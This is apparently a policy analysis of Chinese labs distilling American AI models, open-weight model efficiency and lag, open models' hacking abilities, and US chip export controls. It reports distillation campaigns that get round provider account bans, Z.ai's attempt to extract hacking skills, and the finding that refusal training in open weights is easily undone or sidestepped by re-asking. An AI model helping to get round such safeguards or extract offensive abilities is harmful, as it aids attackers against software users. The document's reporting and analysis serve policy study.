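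In June Anthropic wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, and accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* (2026) describes the letter. The newest counts, from Anthropic's September report, are shown here beside the earlier ones.

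| Company | February | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | 28.8 million (April 22 to June 5) | 151 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | | No count |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | | | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | | | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

All the figures are minimums. The two counts for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Even if every exchange in the June count took place in May and early June, at least 122 million more took place over the next 56 days. That is about 2.2 million a day, compared with the average of 640,000 a day implied by the June letter. Either Alibaba's traffic more than tripled after the letter, or Anthropic later attributed accounts to Alibaba that it had missed earlier.

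Some laboratories didn't need accounts of their own. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It also says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept at least some of them for training. If so, Moonshot obtained training data and avoided using its own chips to answer those requests.

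Also in September, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory on Chinese companies distilling American models. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

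The dates in the advisory do not support all of this. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released the first V3 in December 2024 and the first R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve came out later, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August. DeepSeek updated both models several times in 2025, so the agencies may mean the later versions. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, after the period the agencies give for the campaign, late 2024 to mid-2025. Of the listed models, DeepSeek could have used only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini" to train the first R1, the release that made many people doubt chip controls.

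The list for Moonshot is also imprecise. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* repeats its total of 18 American models. That total counts one model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and by its nickname, Nano Banana. It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone may download and train on. The agencies say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and Kratsios had already made a similar accusation, but Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign is mostly about Claude Opus models.

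The companies have said little in reply. None of the three that Anthropic accused in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, and Alibaba had not answered the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when it covered the June letter. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". SenseTime appeared in Anthropic's report three months later. Earlier, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their 2025 *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but conceded that its pre-training text came from the web and so included answers that OpenAI's models had written.

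Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when American officials raised it at a meeting in Chengdu in July. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitment.

### What the exchanges amount to

If an average exchange is 2,000 tokens long, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February count contain 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which may fit long programming sessions better. The table applies these lengths to the February count and to the five September counts, which add up to about 190 million exchanges over different periods.

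| Exchanges | At 2,000 tokens each | At 10,000 tokens each | At 25,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 32 billion (0.2% of V3's pre-training text) | 160 billion (1.1%) | 400 billion (2.7%) |
| 190 million | 380 billion (2.6%) | 1.9 trillion (13%) | 4.8 trillion (32%) |

The largest figures overstate how much new text the laboratories got. An agent usually resends the earlier conversation at every step, so long sessions repeat much of the same text. The laboratories also used many exchanges to grade or clean other material. Most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Z.ai over ten days in June were used to clean reasoning that Z.ai had already collected.

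Even the smallest figure is large for post-training. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data contained 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would have been reasonable. The exchanges could therefore supply much of the data that teaches a model to reason and use tools, though they would add almost nothing to its general knowledge of language and the world.

Training on this material is cheap. V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and training takes about six operations per parameter, so one pass over 32 billion tokens would take about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP. At the chip speed and rental prices used earlier for the 10²⁶ FLOP run, that is about 5,000 chip-hours, or $7,500 to $15,000. Buying the answers would cost more, about $480,000 at Moonshot's price of $15 per million tokens for K3. The expensive part of the work runs on the chips of the teacher's developer, where American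 export rules don't apply to it.

Lambert draws the same conclusion about Chinese laboratories. A company that has money but can't buy enough chips can use access to a closed model as a substitute for computing power, and he thinks obtaining banned accounts is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. A former Alibaba engineer similarly told Reuters that a laboratory can pay for one difficult answer and train on it repeatedly.

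Distillation did not remove the need for pre-training, which still takes chips. Training V3 on its original text took about 460 times as much arithmetic as one pass over the February exchanges. Someone who only wants a decent model can download a pre-trained one, as the Shanghai researchers did with Qwen, but a laboratory that wants to match the best American models needs a base as good as theirs. The student with 1.7 billion parameters was too weak a base to learn what its teacher offered.

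The student model's developer also needs its own chips for reinforcement learning. Lambert explains that the student has to learn from its own attempts, and that generating them takes most of the computing power. A better model can grade the attempts but can't generate them for the student.

Distillation probably saves the most compute in research, which uses far more than the final training run. Answers from a leading model can replace some of the synthetic data a follower would otherwise have to produce and give it examples of good reasoning.

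### Whether distillation explains China's progress

An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Lambert sides mostly with the second view. In his later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he says that a teacher's answers help most at the start of post-training, particularly when a laboratory enters a field where it is far behind. A long process of filtering data and reinforcement learning follows. Since reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance than it used to, he expects distillation to matter less over time. He also notes that teams building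 open models have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers and have often done better with a smaller one, which fits the programming experiment. Based on the timeline, he thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, contrary to the advisory.

DeepSeek's own research supports the idea that a laboratory doesn't need a teacher's reasoning. Before R1, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to its pre-trained model, without any reasoning examples. R1-Zero learned to reason well, though its text was often hard to read and mixed languages. Starting with a small set of examples made the process smoother and more efficient.

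Chinese laboratories also distil their own models. Hugging Face describes how DeepSeek, for its V4 model, trained a separate expert for each field and then had all the experts grade a single student. Xiaomi and Z.ai use related methods. The teachers are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model, so a technical report that mentions distillation may not be referring to distillation from Claude or GPT. The experts' own training may still have started with answers from American models, but the reports don't show whether it did.

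The newsletter Interconnected argues that Chinese laboratories distil American models because they are short of data. American laboratories pay specialist companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor to have experts write and assess training material, and China has no comparable industry. Distillation is the quickest way for independent laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to fill the gap, while laboratories inside large companies such as Alibaba and Xiaomi can use their parents' data. Interconnected concludes that an end to distillation would set Chinese laboratories back only temporarily, because a data industry is much easier to build than advanced chipmaking machines.

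Anthropic's later counts fit only part of this account. Alibaba, which should need distillation least, had by far the most exchanges, and Anthropic also listed Xiaomi. Lambert's judgement that DeepSeek's use was negligible rested on the 150,000 exchanges known in February, and Anthropic counted 80 times as many in two weeks of July. The growth shows that these companies found the answers worth a great deal of effort, but not how much their models improved.

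The gap between American and Chinese models also doesn't clearly show how much capability distillation passes on. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the Washington think tank SCSP, tracks that gap on Epoch AI's capabilities index. It shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before the campaigns in the advisory or just as they began, and the gap grew during their first year. By mid-2026 it was about 5 points, with Fable 5 at 163 and K3 at 158. SCSP, which wants stronger action against distillation, accepts that benchmark scores alone can't separate the effect of distillation from that of Chinese engineering.

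A real interruption of access would be better evidence, and something close to one happened in late 2026. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One of the people who described the delay to Reuters blamed it partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Anthropic says Z.ai had tried earlier in the year to extract hacking skills from Anthropic's Fable 5 but gave up because of that model's stronger safeguards. Z.ai's staff then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they judged easier to use.

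The safeguards probably don't explain the whole delay. GLM-5.5 is about four times the size of Z.ai's existing 750-billion-parameter model, and a model that large takes far more computing power to train, whatever data is used. The American rule on rented computing took effect on November 19, too late to have caused much of the delay before then. But Z.ai had still hoped to finish by the end of the year, and the source said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on the existing base, and says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

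## What the efficient open models of 2025 and 2026 show

GLM-5.4 is one of a series of open-weight models that came close to larger or costlier closed ones. The series began with DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which many people took as proof that good AI no longer needed many chips. These models matter for controls on both chips and weights because their training costs show how far a shortage of chips holds a developer back, and their release dates show how long a dangerous ability stays out of public reach.

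### How DeepSeek saved computing power

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model like Kimi K3 and uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Most layers contain 256 experts, from which the software picks eight per token. Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an eighteenth of what a model of the same size that used all its parameters would have needed. The design saves money only if the work is spread evenly across experts, because otherwise the other chips must wait for those holding popular experts. During training, DeepSeek's software evened out the load by slightly lowering the scores used to pick overloaded experts and raising those of underused ones.

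DeepSeek saved memory and time by using lower-precision arithmetic. Most developers at the time trained with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did most of its multiplication in 8 bits, which halves the data a chip has to store and move and lets it do about twice as many operations a second. Eight bits can express only 256 different values, so one very large number in a block can force the small ones to round to zero. DeepSeek scaled each small tile of numbers separately, so a very large number affects only its own tile. It also kept a more precise copy of the weights and added the tiny corrections from each training step to that copy.

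The third saving was in attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention relies on the key-value cache, a stored record of earlier tokens, and reading it can leave a processor waiting for data. V3 has 61 layers, each with 128 "heads" that track different relationships in the text. In the standard design, each layer would store 32,768 numbers per token. DeepSeek stored a compressed record of 576 numbers and computed the rest from it when needed. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, at one byte per number, this shrinks the cache from about 200 GB, enough to fill the memory of two and a half H100s, to 3.5 GB. Rivals had also reduced their caches. Meta's Llama 3.1 cut its cache sixteenfold by letting groups of heads share entries, so DeepSeek's advantage over its rivals was three- or fourfold.

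The American export rules led DeepSeek to develop one more technique. It trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with less than half the chip-to-chip data transfer speed. DeepSeek wrote low-level code that reserved some of each chip's cores for moving data, to minimize how much the slow connections delayed computation.

DeepSeek published its methods, and competitors adopted them. According to its model card, Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses a version of DeepSeek's compressed attention in 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use Moonshot's own method, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of a record that grows with every token.

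### What the $5.6 million paid for

In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek estimated the cost of the final training run by multiplying its chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. In its 2025 *Nature* paper, it did the same for R1, which it made by training V3 further.

| Step | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training V3 | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Teaching V3 to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
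| Post-training V3 | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Turning V3 into R1 | 147,000 | $0.29 million |

The three V3 rows add up to the widely cited $5.6 million. Together they represent 57 days of computing on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used.

This is roughly what someone who already had DeepSeek's recipe, data and code would pay to repeat the run on rented chips. DeepSeek stated that it had left out earlier research and experiments, which would include any failed runs. The figure also omits salaries, data collection and hardware purchases. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, 2,048 H800s would cost about $61 million, excluding servers, buildings and power.

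Denain and Wu's figures allow a rough estimate of the missing research costs. If V3's final run took 10% to 23% of research and development compute, as final runs did at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, the total would be about $25 million to $58 million. Amodei gave a much higher estimate in his January 2025 essay. Relying on reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, he concluded that its total spending was not vastly different from that of American laboratories. Those chips served all of DeepSeek's work, not only V3, and Amodei runs a competitor.

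DeepSeek's cost advantage over American companies also shrinks when the comparison is between training runs. Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out half a year before V3, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. V3's final run was therefore perhaps five to ten times cheaper, when the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability was already falling about fourfold a year. DeepSeek was ahead of that trend, but not by the factor of hundreds that comes from comparing its final run with an American company's whole budget.

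### The models that followed

Chinese developers made a lot of progress with training runs about the size of V3's. The table combines training estimates and scores from Epoch AI's capabilities index.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| DeepSeek R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
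| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

The updated R1 tied Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with about an eighth of the compute. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months with about an eleventh of the compute. The exact ratios are unreliable, because Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative and thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. Still, a follower can clearly match the leader's level from a few months earlier with a small fraction of the compute used in the leader's final training run.

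For more than a year after V3, most of the Chinese open models in Epoch AI's data used between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip shortage could explain this, but OpenAI, which had far more chips, used 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. That model scored 141, below the Chinese models of the time.

In 2026 the Chinese developers moved to much larger models. Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Moonshot pre-trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and used a new method, MuonClip, to prevent sudden jumps in the loss that can ruin a run and waste chip time. K3, released a year later, has 104 billion active parameters. Moonshot's launch announcement did not disclose K3's training compute or the chips used. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens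 as K2, pre-training would have taken about 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. Moonshot estimates that K3's design and data made training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's.

There are a few hints about the hardware Chinese developers use. Moonshot tested K3 on writing faster code for Nvidia's H200 and for another maker's accelerators, and late in K3's development an early version did most of the team's work of this kind. Chinese developers also use chips abroad. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, and Moonshot's release plans depend on overseas computing.

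Willison (2026), a programmer who reviews new models on his blog, gives sizes and prices for several others. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion, compared with 750 billion for GLM-5.4. Prices vary far more than sizes. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, while DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which has 304 billion parameters, costs $0.14 and $0.27 for the same amounts. V4 Flash cost about three cents a task to run on a model quality index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and models of similar quality cost ten times as much.

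The smallest of these models may matter most to someone with little hardware. Qwen 3.8 27B has 27 billion parameters, which Willison considers an excellent size for a well-equipped laptop. In August 2026 it scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point below the much larger GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. Part of its ability comes from extra inference, because by default it reasons at enormous length, which Willison calls "wildly overthinking things". Scores like this can make small models look more capable than they are. The 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 93% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97%, but 49% on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 72%.

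### The gap to the best closed models

The gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index has gone up and down since it reached about 9 points in November 2025. Kimi K2.5 was 6 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, K2.6 was 8 behind GPT-5.5 Pro in April, and K3 was 5 behind Claude Fable 5 in the summer.

In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on Epoch AI's index, 16 points above K3. But Moonshot had just published the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found K3.1 Pro level with Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives Fable 5.1 a score of 166 on Epoch AI's index. If the two models are also level on that index, K3.1 Pro trails Fable 5.2 by about 8 points. Epoch AI calculated that open models trailed by four months on average after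 January 2026.

The gap at release has shrunk when measured in time. Raschka counted the days from when a closed model first reached each open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. R1 was 130 days behind, K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64. The gap in points didn't shrink in the same way because the leading closed models have been improving faster, so a two-month lag now means a larger difference in scores. The lag also grows until the next open model comes out, and by December 3 K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lead longer.

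The choice of tests can change these figures by a year. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024, so it matched OpenAI's GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, averaged four benchmarks and judged that Llama 3.1 had only then matched the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that no open model matched GPT-4o until V3.

Measured lags tend to be longer on tests that developers don't control. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on programming. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI wrote itself, so the answers could not have leaked into anyone's training data. CAISI judged the model's overall ability similar to GPT-5.2's, which was six months old. Signal and Syntax, a site that summarises AI research, reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight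 months behind.

Epoch AI found something similar when it gave leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that closed models did best on well-defined tasks like data analysis, and that open models struggled even with those. Moonshot concedes that K3's user experience is noticeably worse than that of the best American models. A business that wants a reliable agent may therefore find a larger gap between open and closed models than the indices show.

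### How soon an open model matches a dangerous ability

Among dangerous AI abilities, hacking has the best public evidence. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The second is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

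| Test | Open model | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5 to 6 months |

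AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The Epoch AI row measures the lag up to the model's release. Epoch AI's own figure of six to seven months measures it up to October, two months after the release. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or long-term planning.

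AISI doubted that these figures would continue to hold. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and it would not predict whether open models would follow at the same pace.

K3 fell short of the strongest closed models when CAISI (2026) and AISI tested it together in July. On average, it completed 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it six and seven times. The institutes also gave K3 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The leading closed models achieved the most serious result, running any code on the victim's machine, for 20 of the flaws on average, and K3 for none.

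GLM-5.3 came much closer in August. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own result of 54% on the same Chrome test. K3 had scored 32%, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78%. Anthropic's security researchers, whom Willison quotes, then tried GLM-5.3 on 100 of their own tasks. It took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 had never succeeded. So within about five months, an open model nearly matched the ability that alarmed AISI in April.

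Open models can also attack real software, at costs low enough for a small group. Browser makers often publish a security fix in their source code before users receive the update, and in the meantime anyone can study the fix to find the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, had GLM-5.3 do this for six releases of Firefox. The model produced attacks that work after a single click, for roughly $1,000 each. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model has 320 billion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it would run on five chips with 80 GB of memory each. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost AISI an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised prices, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus.

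The evidence on biological weapons is much more limited. AISI warns that its hacking results are not evidence of other abilities. In Moonshot's tests, K3 answered 93.5% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly, slightly more than Fable 5. On a harder exam that covers many fields, K3 scored 43.5% and Fable 5 scored 53.3%. An open model released soon after the best closed one may therefore know nearly as much science. But answering exam questions is very different from guiding someone through laboratory work, and testing that would require people in laboratories. The general lag of four to eight months is a reasonable first guess for biology, but the actual lag could be much shorter or longer.

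### What happens to the safeguards

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor requests or ban customers. The remaining safeguard is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, but AISI points out that people who hold the weights can often undo it easily. AISI seldom had to undo it. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly when asked to work out how a compiled program works, and AISI simply asked again. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the joint test either.

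The institutes tested the American models with safeguards switched off to measure the most they could do. The public versions block much of this work. An attacker without special access can realistically choose between a closed model that refuses and may get the attempt reported, and an open model that is a few months behind but complies. The open model can be more useful to that attacker long before it matches the closed model's capabilities.

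Z.ai accepted some of this reasoning and held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners examined the model. The delay gives defenders a short head start but doesn't restrict use once the weights are out, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* adds that the White House's voluntary safety reviews reportedly don't cover open models yet.

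Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replied that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. In October a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures strained the people who respond to attacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described this as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but he also took the strain as a sign that more people were repairing software.

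### Whether the chip controls failed

Graylin and Rosenwasser consider the controls a failure and cite the wide use of Chinese models. On the model marketplace OpenRouter, Chinese open models accounted for less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think are both built on Qwen.

These numbers overstate the shift. As Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes, most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter. Traffic is also measured in tokens, so a token that costs a few hundred-thousandths of a cent counts as much as one that costs fifty times more. Chinese models have won a large share of price-sensitive customers, but their share of all AI use is certainly smaller.

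Chinese laboratories also relied on American chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia hardware designed to comply with the rules, and Moonshot depends on computing power abroad. Their success shows that the controls let through enough chips to train good models that trail the leaders, not that chips don't matter. But chips alone don't produce a good open model. Amazon has plenty of chips, yet Raschka found that its Ergo model, released on December 1, 2026, was 175 days behind the best closed models, almost three times K3.1 Pro's lag at release.

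In an essay, Epoch AI examines how a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A poorer laboratory might invent better methods, but richer ones can run more experiments and hire more easily. A junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. A poorer laboratory might also copy the leaders, as a small academic team did when it nearly reproduced DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 within seven months. But the leaders can copy its methods too, especially if its models are open, and they keep improving while it trains. Training on a stronger model's answers helps followers most, and Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the compute they need severalfold, but less than tenfold.

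Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that efficiency probably couldn't make up for a tenfold shortage, and that the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. So far this forecast has held on Epoch's own index, where the gap was about 8 points in April and is about the same now. The strongest evidence against the forecast was the release of Moonshot's K3 in July. Lambert called K3 the closest that open models had come to the frontier since DeepSeek's R1. Lambert also thought K3 was more telling than R1, because DeepSeek had been quick to adopt a new technique, while Moonshot had improved every part of a familiar one.

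Evidence that controls slow training has grown since then, but most of it is recent and comes from unnamed insiders. It includes the expected further delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The Business Times also reports that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

Chip shortages show up more directly in serving customers. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it lacked computing power, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. The shortage didn't push up its list prices, and in October Moonshot priced K3.1 Pro a third below K3, though it charges double for a faster version. A company that publishes its weights can let others serve the model. Within hours of K3's release, Willison counted seven providers on OpenRouter, most of them charging Moonshot's price. Any of them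 outside China can use chips that Moonshot can't buy. Moonshot loses revenue and data this way, which may be why K3's licence requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement with it.

So far, the controls seem to have limited how many users Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments they can run more than how often they release good models. A release needs only one successful training run, and people can then run the model on chips anywhere in the world. Chip controls therefore protect against small groups only by delaying releases. If each major Moonshot model is two months behind when it comes out and the next follows six months later, the lag grows to eight months and averages five. With a year between releases, it grows to fourteen months and averages eight. If cutting off Moonshot's overseas computing lengthened the interval from six months to a year, defenders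 would gain about three months on average, provided that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai slowed down as well.

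## Whether chip controls can limit running models as well as training them

American chip rules were first meant to limit training. At first they restricted arithmetic and connection speeds but not memory, which often matters more for running a model. In September 2026, Ansari still described compute governance as governance of training. Two months later, the Commerce Department issued a rule meant to cover running models as well, but it set the limit in a unit that measures only arithmetic.

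### What each rule measured

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes American export rules, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI, so its TPP is about 15,800.

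| Date | What the rule limited | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Arithmetic and the speed of connections between chips | Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China, with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Arithmetic, much more strictly | Sales of the A800 and H800 ended, and Nvidia designed the H20 |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use | Chinese chipmakers fell back on stockpiles, smuggling and domestic suppliers |
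| January 2025 | The total TPP each country could import | The government never enforced it |
| April 2025 | Sales of the H20 | Sales stopped, and Washington lifted the restriction in July |
| January 2026 | Arithmetic and memory speed | Nvidia could apply to sell the H200 to China |
| November 2026 | The TPP a data centre provides to Chinese companies | Data centres abroad need licences for large Chinese customers |

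The early rules gave Chinese buyers a lot of time to buy chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) estimates that they bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year before October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, less than 2% of the H800s bought that year.

The January 2025 rule would have capped most countries at 790 million TPP over three years, or roughly 50,000 H100s each. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), chips below the control threshold, including the H20, would not have counted towards the cap. The cap would therefore not have limited how many chips like the H20, which are suited to running models, a country could buy.

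### Why the H20 was good at running models

To write one token, a chip has to read from memory every weight that the model uses. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each and runs on one chip for a single user. An H100 reads 3.4 terabytes a second, enough to read the 70 gigabytes of weights and write a token at most about 49 times a second. The H20 reads 4.0 terabytes a second, so it can write up to about 57 tokens. The H20 does arithmetic only about 15% as fast as the H100, but that hardly matters here because, at two operations per weight, its processor could keep up with about 2,100 tokens a second, compared with about 14,000 for the H100.

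The H100 catches up when it serves many users at once, because it can then produce a token for each of them every time it reads the weights. In this example, arithmetic speed would become the limit at about 37 users on the H20 and about 290 on the H100. But each user also needs memory for a key-value cache. After loading the weights, the H100 has 10 of its 80 gigabytes left, and the H20 has 26 of its 96. Long chains of reasoning fill that space quickly, so the H100 may never serve enough users to benefit from its faster arithmetic.

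Somala reports that with few users at a time, the H20 generated up to 20% more tokens a second than the H100 and had 25% less delay between tokens. Compressed caches like DeepSeek's reduce this advantage by letting a chip serve more users at once, which makes fast arithmetic useful again for short and medium-length texts. For very long texts, memory remains the limit even with compression.

Chinese customers had bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025. These equal about 224,000 H100s in arithmetic speed, measured as total processing performance (TPP), but about 1.76 million in memory speed. Neither number is right for every job, but any estimate of China's computing power that uses TPP greatly understates how much these chips add to its capacity for running models.

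The April 2025 ban came after most of those purchases and lasted only until July. While it was in force, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of chips into China, according to a Financial Times report cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Many were B200s, which are far more powerful than the H20. When Washington lifted the ban, Beijing restricted H20 imports.

### The H200, which Beijing didn't want

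In January the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) agreed to consider applications to sell China chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Somala had wanted the government to pay attention to memory, but these limits are generous enough that an H100 would fall well below both.

The United States banned the H20, which was useful mostly for inference, and nine months later allowed sales of the H200, which is good at both training and inference. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of the H200's generation.

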